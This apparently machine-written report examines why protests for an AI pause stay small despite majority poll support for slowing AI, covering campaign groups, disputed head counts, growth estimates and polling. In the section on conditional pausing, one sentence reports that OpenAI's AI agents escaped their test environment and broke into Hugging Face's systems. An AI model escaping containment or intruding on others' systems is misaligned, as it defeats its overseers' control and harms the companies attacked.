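# Why protests for an AI pause stay small although most people want AI slowed

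## The pause demand, the campaign groups and the question

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to building AI systems more powerful than the most capable existing ones until stated conditions are met. Since 2023, a handful of campaign groups in Europe and the United States have marched, petitioned and lobbied for one. In polls in the United States and elsewhere, large majorities say they worry about AI and want it to slow down, but marches for a pause have drawn between a few dozen and about a thousand people.

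### What a pause would stop

The demand took shape in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. Fortune (2023) reported that its signers wanted every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Training is the long computation that produces a model, as opposed to the use of a finished one. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, but the companies did not pause.

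The campaign group PauseAI (2024) later specified that the halt would cover training any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear programmes. The agency would approve large training runs and new releases, and would look for secret runs by tracking chips, monitoring energy use and inspecting data centres. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images for cancer, would be exempt. Work could resume once developers could guarantee safety and democratic institutions had control. PauseAI concedes that nobody may ever find a way to guarantee safety, in which case it would never allow the training and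 the pause would become a permanent ban.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), so a ceiling at GPT-4's level is now far below the frontier. Da Rui and Fournes, two of PauseAI's organisers, call for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, backed by a binding treaty, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, but give no number for the ceiling. They argue that a movement needs one clear demand, though they see the pause as a means to an end and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

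Slowing AI is a weaker idea than pausing it, because the work continues at a lower speed. PauseAI keeps a separate list of measures that would only slow AI, including a ban on training with copyrighted material and legal liability for developers when people commit crimes with their models. People in the industry usually call slowing down "pacing". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of July 2026, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, which someone could support while opposing an immediate pause.

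In a conditional pause, developers promise to stop only if something else happens first. The American group Stop the AI Race wants every major lab's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined its San Francisco march largely because he thought the companies could meet that demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) points out that Anthropic's institute had said something close to it, and adds that he was not calling for anyone to outlaw language models.

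A danger sign can also trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a policy paper, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops some of its research, the other developers are told and stop related work too, and they put safety precautions in place before anyone resumes. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made looser promises of this sort. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bernie Sanders's Senate office therefore went a little too far in September 2026 when it complained, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises.

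"Freeze" is the newest and loosest term. The American group Irreplaceable chose it for a national walkout on 20 October 2026. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED, in *Freeze AI Now* (2026), described the aim as a pause on development so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. A freeze in this sense would end with American legislation, whereas PauseAI's pause would end with proof of safety. But in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, politicians endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", so even one organisation does not keep the terms distinct.

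A moratorium is a pause that a government imposes, and it need not apply to AI models. In March 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one that would stop the expansion of data centres until Congress had a framework for AI's harms, as Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Regulation instead sets terms under which the work continues. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from two members of the House, would have a federal standards body publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, but Common Dreams noted that companies could ignore them.

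A ban, unlike a pause, has no built-in end. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, includes both: it would permanently ban building superintelligence and stop "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator had rules in force. It defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which on a strict reading might include models already on sale. Other campaigners use the word "ban" less strictly. More than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, as The Decoder reported in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Because that ban could be lifted, it is really a pause on one type of system.

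### Arguments for and against

The main argument for a pause is that AI could cause human extinction. Companies are trying to build systems that outthink people at nearly every task, and nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue its makers' goals. If it pursued others, people might be unable to switch it off, and they would get no second try. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on a proposed treaty, argues that development should stop in every country, and stop short of superintelligence, because a superintelligence built in one country would threaten people in all of them and safety researchers may need far more time than a race allows. In 2023 hundreds of experts, along with the heads of the leading labs, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, which ControlAI quotes in *Top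 AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*. The statement gives no probability, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told PauseAI (2026) that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 per cent if the companies succeed, a far stronger claim than the signers made. Some supporters care as much about who decides how much AI to build. Elmore, in *Pause World*, expects a treaty to put that decision under democratic oversight.

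Opponents mostly doubt that a pause would work or that it would be fair. The economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" in a round-up of objections by The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Each company has the same worry about its rivals, which Fortune (2026) found was why the labs wanted governments to hold everyone to the same rules. Others suspect the labs of wanting protection from competitors. Critics told Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, that a slowdown could entrench the leading firms just as others were catching up. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that advocates of a moratorium had not said how it would operate, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. PauseAI admits that a limit on computing power stops less each year,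 because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for training. It proposes restricting the publication of such algorithms, which would seriously harm open research.

### The campaign groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, Netherlands, in May 2023 and took the name from the Future of Life Institute's letter, according to Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI wants a global pause under a treaty and has national groups, including PauseAI UK, in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US, led by the biologist Holly Elmore, wants the same treaty but is a separate organisation. The two fell out publicly in 2026, and *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* is largely about whether campaigners should attack the character of people who work at AI labs.

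Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both former members of PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out of PauseAI because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Under its founders, Stop AI demanded a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans and the destruction of every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level. Both founders have since left, but the group still wanted a permanent international ban in February 2026, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Its methods require far more of people than a march does. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail after a sit-in at OpenAI's headquarters, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

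Stop the AI Race, which demands the conditional pause that drew Sloan, was protesting in San Francisco by March 2026. The British group Pull the Plug was new when it helped PauseAI UK organise a march through London in February 2026. It does not ask for a pause. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a London march on 5 December 2026, it demands democratic oversight and regulation of AI, with surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage among its reasons. Irreplaceable began in August 2026, with climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions among its founders. It wants a freeze now and binding federal rules by the start of 2030.

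### The question

Every campaign has far more sympathisers than marchers, because agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and a march takes a day, and sometimes a train fare and an awkward conversation at work. Sympathisers here are people who agree with a campaign's demand, whether or not they act on it. The question is why the gap is so wide for the campaign to pause AI.

PauseAI's 2024 proposal cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of Americans supported a pause, but Sloan put attendance at the San Francisco march of July 2026 in the low hundreds. The Bay Area has about six million adults. If their views match the country's, about four million of them agreed with the marchers, and perhaps one in fifteen thousand of those came. Most of the rest had probably never heard of the march, which partly explains the low turnout. But a similar demand about a similar kind of catastrophe once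 drew far more people. On 12 June 1982, a crowd that Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* puts at one million filled Central Park in New York to call for a nuclear freeze.

Protests for an AI pause are no longer limited to a few dozen people outside an office. PauseAI UK counted more than 300 marchers in London in February 2026, and the October walkout had rallies in 50 cities, though KQED saw only about two dozen people at OpenAI's office. Comparing turnout with public support for slowing AI is also imprecise, because a person who wants AI to slow down may not want it to stop, and some of the London marchers came with Pull the Plug, which never asked for a pause.

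There are seven competing explanations for why the protests stay small. The harm may be too abstract and distant to move people. It may lack victims whom anyone can name or picture. AI may have low salience, meaning that people care more about other issues, whichever side they take on AI. Unions, churches and campus groups, which can bring their members along, may have stayed away. No political party may have taken up the cause. People may not easily be able to say who is wronging them or who has the power to grant a worldwide halt. Or the campaigners may have done too little organising to reach the people who already agree. Da Rui and Fournes lean towards the last explanation. They write that PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 since 2023, and they also blame a widespread belief that nothing can stop AI. Their post is an appeal for funds, so the claim needs checking against evidence from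 people with less at stake.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things. If people stay home because the danger feels distant, a sudden and frightening event should bring them out. If the cause is a lack of allies or weak organising, turnout should rise when unions or paid organisers join, even in a month without such an event. The following sections test the explanations against one kind of evidence at a time, beginning with protest head counts.

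## Counts of protesters, 2023 to December 2026

Head counts for AI protests come from organisers, journalists who attended and marchers who wrote about the protests afterwards. The counts often differ, even for the same march.

### The main protests

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, were the only people at the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In mid-2025 the group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people, according to Miller's *One Year of PauseAI UK* (2026).

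PauseAI also protested in several countries at once on 21 October 2023, the date given in *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement that is probably about the same day, listed seven planned locations in six countries. "Largest" referred to the combined crowds in 2023 but to a single march when PauseAI used the word again in February 2026, so the two records are not directly comparable.

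That march, on 28 February 2026, went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, and its size is disputed. PauseAI counted more than 300. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug, the co-organiser, claimed 500 for the whole day, including the discussion assembly afterwards. The peak and the day's total could both be right. Evans's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026) reports only 100 activists at the opening rally, but more people may have joined along the route. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer remembers marching with "thousands", but neither organiser claimed anything close to that, although both had reason to claim a big crowd. Miller later called his own figure of 300 "highly uncertain", because the crowd had grown too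 big for anyone to see all of it at once.

Crowds in San Francisco have been about as small. Three days after the London march, about three dozen people from a loose campaign called QuitGPT stood outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. They had gathered at short notice over OpenAI's new contract with the Pentagon. By Sloan's estimate, a Stop the AI Race march from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's on 11 July drew a crowd in the low hundreds. In November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

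Counts of PauseAI's London march on 21 November 2026 conflict. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000, but it was written two weeks later for a small AI news site and gives no basis for the number. The number may well be PauseAI's own, since the same sentence repeats the group's description of the rally as its largest to date. *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), published by the Turkish news site Haberler on the evening of the march, reports that "hundreds" walked from the BBC to Downing Street. A crowd of 800 would fit both descriptions, as would 600 with generous rounding. The 1,000 figure is best treated as an upper limit.

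Two weeks later Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a march along the same route. Mills again put the crowd in the hundreds.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Demand | Organisers' count | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI UK | Pause | 2 (Miller, quoted by Foot) | – |
| 2023 to mid-2025 | London | PauseAI UK | Pause | Miller: under 50 at the largest | – |
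| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | AI chiefs to back a pause; democratic oversight of AI | PauseAI: more than 300. Pull the Plug: 500 over the day | Transformer: 300 at peak. Evans: 100 at the opening rally. Extinction Rebellion UK: "thousands" |
| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT | Against OpenAI's military contract | – | Platformer: about three dozen |
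| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI to Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | – | Sloan, a marcher: low hundreds |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | AI safety campaigners | Ban on recursive self-improvement | – | IBTimes UK: more than 100 |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI | Moratorium on advanced AI | "Largest" to date | Mills: around 1,000. Haberler: hundreds |
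| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and democratic oversight | – | Mills: hundreds |

### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in June 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled "(very) roughly" every seven months. At that rate, a crowd of N people would grow to N × 2^(t/7) after t months. The doubling time between any two counts is the number of months between them divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one.

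In a comment under *One Year of PauseAI UK*, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi wrote that turnout was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and surprisingly low in February 2025. In June 2025 more than 100 people signed up for a protest at DeepMind and about 75 came, though Transformer put that summer's crowd at a few dozen. The 300 people who marched in February 2026 included Pull the Plug's supporters, who by Miller's account were half the march. Counting only people who had come to ask for a pause, Trazzi estimated turnout over the series at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, which he did not think was clearly exponential growth. His figure of 40 is hard to reconcile with his own figure of 75, which suggests the counts are imprecise.

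The crowd grew from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, a fifteenfold rise in 27 months. It doubled every 6.9 months on average, which is almost exactly Miller's figure. If the end point is Trazzi's count of 150, the doubling time is 9.3 months. The crowd was no bigger in May 2024, and starting from then gives a doubling time of 5.4 months for 300 people and 7.2 for 150. Starting with the two men outside DeepMind gives under five months. Seven months is a fair middle value, but the estimate varies by a factor of two depending on the start and end points.

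The November 2026 march came after Miller made the claim, so it is a better test. If crowds double every seven months, 300 people in late February become about 710 by 21 November. That fits both reported counts, "hundreds" and "around 1,000", so the claim passed, but the test was easy. The doubling time would be five months if 1,000 people came and 21 months if only 400 did. In June, Miller had also set a target of a London protest at least twice the size of February's within about six months. PauseAI met it if the higher count is anywhere near right.

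Even if the claim holds and marches double in size every seven months, London would not see its first march of 100,000 until the autumn of 2030. Growing from 1,000 marchers to 100,000 takes about 6.6 doublings, or 46 months. With a doubling time of 9.3 months it would take more than five years, and with one of five months, under three. Trazzi made a similar calculation for February 2029, a date by which some forecasters expect AI to outdo human experts, and got about 10,000 protesters. Miller's hopeful scenario has a million people marching on Westminster, a hundred times as many. He attributes the difference to an AI disaster that frightens the public, so even in his account steady growth is not enough.

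There are good reasons not to extend the curve. It rests on about five protests, and some of the counts could be wrong by half. The later counts are also of a coalition march, while the earlier ones are of PauseAI protests. Small groups double easily, since 20 people become 40 if each brings a friend, but that would not bring 50,000 people to Westminster. A list of a group's largest protests will also tend to rise because it leaves out the smaller ones. The San Francisco crowds did not grow steadily. They numbered in the low hundreds in July and something over 100 in November, although the July march was on a Saturday and the November one on a working day.

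Miller's own explanation of the growth makes steady doubling doubtful. He assumes that the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve, and he expects more people to reach their threshold as AI improves. If the evidence builds at a steady pace, the share of people who have reached their threshold grows by a smaller percentage each month, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The doubling time can hold only if the evidence accelerates, as Miller thinks it will. The model also assumes that a lack of worry limits turnout, although polls already find that most people are worried.

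He gave a different explanation for the poor turnout in February 2025, writing that he was busy and put much less work into organising that protest, and that attendance "is always strongly correlated with the work spent organising". This is the closest the head counts come to favouring one explanation for small protests, too little organising, over the others. But he was asking for money at the time, and the causation could run the other way, since people work harder on a march they expect to be big.

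### Other crowds in the same months

The far-right activist Tommy Robinson gathered up to 150,000 people in London in September 2025 and tens of thousands on 16 May 2026, according to *UK far-right group stages anti-immigration protest in London* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026). At 150,000, the September rally was 500 times the size of the 300-person AI march in February and 150 times the highest count for November. Robinson's crowds also shrank between the two dates, which is another reason not to project a movement's growth from its largest protests.

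Americans were still demonstrating about other issues in October 2026. On 17 October, No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against Donald Trump, held thousands of gatherings across the country to promote early voting, according to KQED's *No Kings Draws Crowds With Focus On Early Voting* (2026). Three days later, about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office for the walkout to freeze AI.

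The two protests differed in several ways, any of which might account for the gap in turnout. No Kings met on a Saturday, two and a half weeks before national elections, and had a president to oppose. The walkout was on a Tuesday and asked people to leave work. No Kings also had hundreds of partner organisations, including the long-established American Civil Liberties Union, whereas Irreplaceable was two months old. Several of these differences correspond to explanations this report tests, such as missing allies and the lack of a party home, and comparing two head counts cannot separate them.

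### Who the marchers were, and who never heard

People counted at the same protest also came for different reasons. At the February march in London, Transformer's reporter met a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, three picture-book authors and illustrators angry that companies had copied their work, and several people worried about the water that data centres use. One man said he feared extinction. The people the reporter asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not followed it. In San Francisco, most of the QuitGPT protesters Platformer spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal Anthropic customers.

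The mixture can also put off the people the pause campaign most wants. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes joining the London march out of concern about extinction and finding it mostly an attack on billionaire technology bosses. The writer expected to regret having given it "a +1" if newspapers covered it that way too. That person is one of the 300 and also one of Trazzi's 150, which Miller thinks is a little low because many people supported both groups.

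The larger gap in the figures is that they don't include how many people knew about each march. If 300 people marched out of 500 who had heard about it, the campaign would be persuasive but almost unknown, and the remedy would be more publicity. If 300 marched out of a million who had heard about it, nearly everyone who agreed with the campaign would have stayed at home, and the remedy would be a different demand or kind of event.

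About three-quarters of the people who registered for the June 2025 protest attended, by Trazzi's figures. For February 2026, 227 people registered through PauseAI's page, and if about 150 of the marchers were PauseAI's, about two-thirds attended. These ratios are rough because some people turn up without registering, but they suggest that PauseAI UK loses few of its sympathisers between sign-up and the march, and that nearly all of the loss happens earlier, among people who never register.

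## Opinion polls: wide support for slowing AI, low priority

PauseAI UK seems to lose most of its sympathisers before they register for a march, so the size of the loss depends on how many sympathisers there were to begin with. National polls are the best evidence of that number, but their results vary greatly with the question asked. In American polls, support for halting AI development at least temporarily ranges from 30 per cent to more than two-thirds. Far fewer people rank AI among the issues that matter most to them.

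### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026 people inside the AI industry warned publicly that AI agents might slip out of human control, and pollsters soon asked Americans for their views. The clearest figure on the pace of AI comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. It polled 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. The margin of sampling error is plus or minus 2.9 points, so chance alone could not plausibly have produced the majority. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, which makes the result more reliable than a poll of people who volunteered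 to take surveys online.

Most people in both parties were worried about the pace of AI, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press's story on the poll, reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people of 60 or over. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, which opponents of a pause treat as their strongest argument.

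Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 per cent were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 per cent had little or no concern. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, was supported by 86 per cent and opposed by 9 per cent.

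CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about what AI could do for science, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

### Slowing down, regulating or stopping

Quinnipiac's question about pace is the most useful one for judging support for a pause, because respondents had to choose between a halt and a slowdown. Interviewers gave people four options for what American AI companies should do and asked which came closest to their own thinking. Thirty per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent wanted the companies to slow down. So 77 per cent wanted AI development slowed or stopped, but most of them chose a slowdown over a halt.

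Pollsters find much more support for a pause when they ask about it on its own. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. That condition is harder to meet than Quinnipiac's, which only required that someone could evaluate the systems, yet twice as many people accepted it. In the same survey nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to roughly 140 per cent, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both. Development cannot stop and continue slowly at the same time, so those respondents were probably expressing the general direction they wanted AI policy to take, which both options shared.

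The same caution applies to polling on the bill from Sanders and Casar. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill in September 2026, and more than two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported. The bill combines a pause with new rules and a ban on superintelligence, so people who wanted only the rules or only the ban could have said yes, and the poll doesn't show how many wanted the pause itself.

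People also tend to agree with a proposal a pollster reads to them, particularly on a subject they have not thought much about, because agreeing is easier than thinking of an objection. Offering an explicit alternative removes some of that effect, although the choice of alternative also matters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage risks, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten preferred careful development, so fear of China did little to weaken support for caution, but a company could accept that kind of caution without stopping anything.

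Americans prefer strict AI regulation to light regulation by a wide margin. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) puts support for strict regulation at 59 per cent and for minimal regulation, to promote innovation, at 25 per cent. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), says voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. Advocacy groups choose their questions with a result in mind, but independent polls have found similar results.

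| Position | Alternative on offer | Share in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | Oppose | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Careful development | Rapid development to stay ahead of China | 8 in 10 | Balara, December 2025 |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | – | Nearly three-quarters | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
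| Pause until rules exist, plus a ban on superintelligence | – | More than two-thirds | Common Dreams, September 2026 |
| Immediate pause until developers prove safety | – | Just under two-thirds | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| AI is developing too quickly | About right, or too slowly | 64% | Labow, September 2026 |
| Strict regulation | Minimal regulation | 59% | Rutgers University, August 2026 |
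| Stop until someone can evaluate safety | Slow down, or two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |

The polls therefore show that most people want AI to slow down, but not that most want a pause. Counting only people who want a pause narrows the gap between opinion and turnout, but not by much. The earlier estimate that one in 15,000 Bay Area sympathisers came to the San Francisco march in July assumed that about two-thirds of adults agreed with the marchers. If only 30 per cent do, about one in 7,000 came.

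### How few people put AI first

People can sincerely favour slowing AI and still think more about other concerns, such as rent. It is harder to measure how much people care about an issue than whether they support a policy, and the figures for how much they care about AI range from almost zero to about a third.

The lowest figures come from open questions, where pollsters record whatever people say instead of offering a list. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. None is specifically for AI. The nearest is "advancement of computers/technology", which 1 per cent of Americans mentioned in April 2026 and less than half of one per cent in every other month from January to July, according to Gallup (2026). In July that came to about three people in a sample of 1,200, although respondents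 could name more than one problem. In the same poll, 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 12 per cent named immigration. Some worries about AI must have been counted in other categories. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving lorries. He might well have answered "jobs", which Gallup would have counted under unemployment. But only 1 per cent gave that answer in July, so counting a few of them under AI would still leave it a low priority.

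In the same month, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. The economy came first with 29 per cent, and AI was not among the issues that reached 4 per cent, the lowest share listed (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The Argument, an American magazine, instead asked 3,008 registered voters for their top two issues between 29 May and 3 June 2026. AI was among them for 6 per cent of voters, while 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026). The article's title, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, is unfair to the quarter of voters who held that belief without ranking AI in their top two, since people can also care about a third or fourth issue. Their answers are still odd, because someone who really expected human extinction would presumably rank it above petrol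 prices, unless they thought it was a long way off or that nothing they did would make a difference.

Senior congressional staff also expected voters to give AI low priority. In a 2026 survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 6 per cent of respondents expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, with hardly any difference between the parties. Ninety-three per cent expected inflation and the cost of living to be among them.

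A much higher figure came out just before those elections. AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October, and 35 per cent called AI one of the most important issues in their vote, EconoTimes reported. The economy got 85 per cent, the cost of living 84, health care 69 and the war with Iran 64. Those five figures add up to 337 per cent, so the average respondent named at least three issues and perhaps many more. Respondents could call AI important without ranking it above other issues, so the 35 per cent shows a much weaker commitment than The Argument's 6 per cent.

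Gallup's October survey of registered voters gave similar results with a stricter scale. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, health care and the war at the top of the list. EconoTimes reports that 47 per cent of voters rated Iran "extremely important" to their vote, and 30 per cent said the same of data-centre construction. The data-centre figure is high for an issue connected to AI, but for many people the issue is local, and they can oppose a building near their home without wanting a treaty. Warnings about AI also had to compete with inflation that autumn. Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and its importance reached a new high in October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026).

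Low salience probably keeps some sympathisers at home, but it explains less than it seems to, because a march needs only a small minority who put its cause first, and that minority exists. If Bay Area adults resemble the voters in Jain's poll, about 360,000 of them rank AI among their top two issues, and only about one in 1,300 of those marched in July. Some of the 360,000 would not have wanted to march, because they care about jobs or electricity bills, or because they want more AI. But in Jain's poll 27 per cent of voters think extinction likely, and 25 per cent think so without ranking AI in their top two, so about 2 per cent both think extinction likely and rank AI that high. In the Bay Area that would be some 120,000 people who share PauseAI's central fear and its priorities, of whom about one in 450 marched.

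The size of that last group is only an estimate. The 2 per cent is a small difference between two rounded numbers and could easily be 1 or 3, and the Bay Area is not typical of the country. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more before low priority could explain the whole shortfall.

An issue that most people rank low can still draw large protests if someone can reach the few who rank it high. In July 2026 abortion and the environment, including climate change, each got 1 per cent on Gallup's list, and guns got less than half of one per cent. All three have brought very large crowds onto American streets, and they have organisations with decades of experience and long membership lists.

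### Before and after September

Most of the support for slowing AI was there before the warnings of September 2026. In June, a majority of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*. When pollsters ask about a pause alone, support has been close to two-thirds in the polls PauseAI cited in 2024, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey and the 2026 Data for Progress poll. The wording differed each time, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge.

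Polls that repeat a question word for word measure change better. Every year or so Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50 per cent were more concerned in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026, when it surveyed 3,488 adults. Polls of about that size can differ by about 2.5 points by chance, so opinion may not have changed.

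Quinnipiac asked about AI in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. Between the first two polls, the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64, according to the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Expectations of AI in daily life hardly changed between the March poll, about six months before the warnings, and the September poll, soon after them, when 53 per cent expected more harm than good. That question is a poor test of the warnings' effect, because someone can become frightened of rogue AI agents and still expect AI to be useful for writing emails.

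How much priority people give AI is even harder to compare across polls. Gallup's July figures for technology predate the warnings. Most of the difference between Jain's 6 per cent in June and AP-NORC's 35 per cent for AI in October probably comes from AP-NORC letting people choose as many issues as they like, rather than from a rise in concern.

Some writers on AI campaigning cite a finding from the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public attitudes to AI, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Its survey covered more than 10,000 people in five countries. American polls that repeat their questions have found much smaller changes, and those were towards more concern. The fall is therefore more likely to come from a change in the question or the mix of countries than from many people changing their minds. It should not count as a trend unless the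 same question went to comparable samples both times.

The lower figure could be right without contradicting Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. Quinnipiac's 1,202 respondents were all American and were polled days after prominent warnings. They were asked about a threat to human survival, which could come from people misusing AI as well as from AI escaping control. The 73 per cent also includes everyone who was "somewhat" concerned. Only 38 per cent were "very" concerned, which is close to Seismic's 36. When Quinnipiac made the same respondents choose which worried them more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to do harm and only 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents.

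### Strength of feeling and willingness to act

Many of the people in these majorities do not feel strongly about AI. They are more often cautious, and few people march because they feel cautious. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 American adults how they felt about advances in AI and let them pick any number of words. The most common choice was "cautious", at 54 per cent, followed by "concerned" at 47 and "skeptical" at 38 (YouGov, 2026).

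Anger may be a better guide than worry to who will protest. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. In the latest survey, half of Americans said they were worried, as did 48 per cent of those who used AI every day, so worrying about AI does not stop people from relying on it. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, writes assignments with AI's help and is deeply concerned about its effects on children. Kelly Opp, a retirement-age Republican in New Mexico, fears that AI will make people lazy and less connected to each other, but said the speed of its development "doesn't really bother me". Pollsters would count both as worried, but neither seems likely to join a march on OpenAI.

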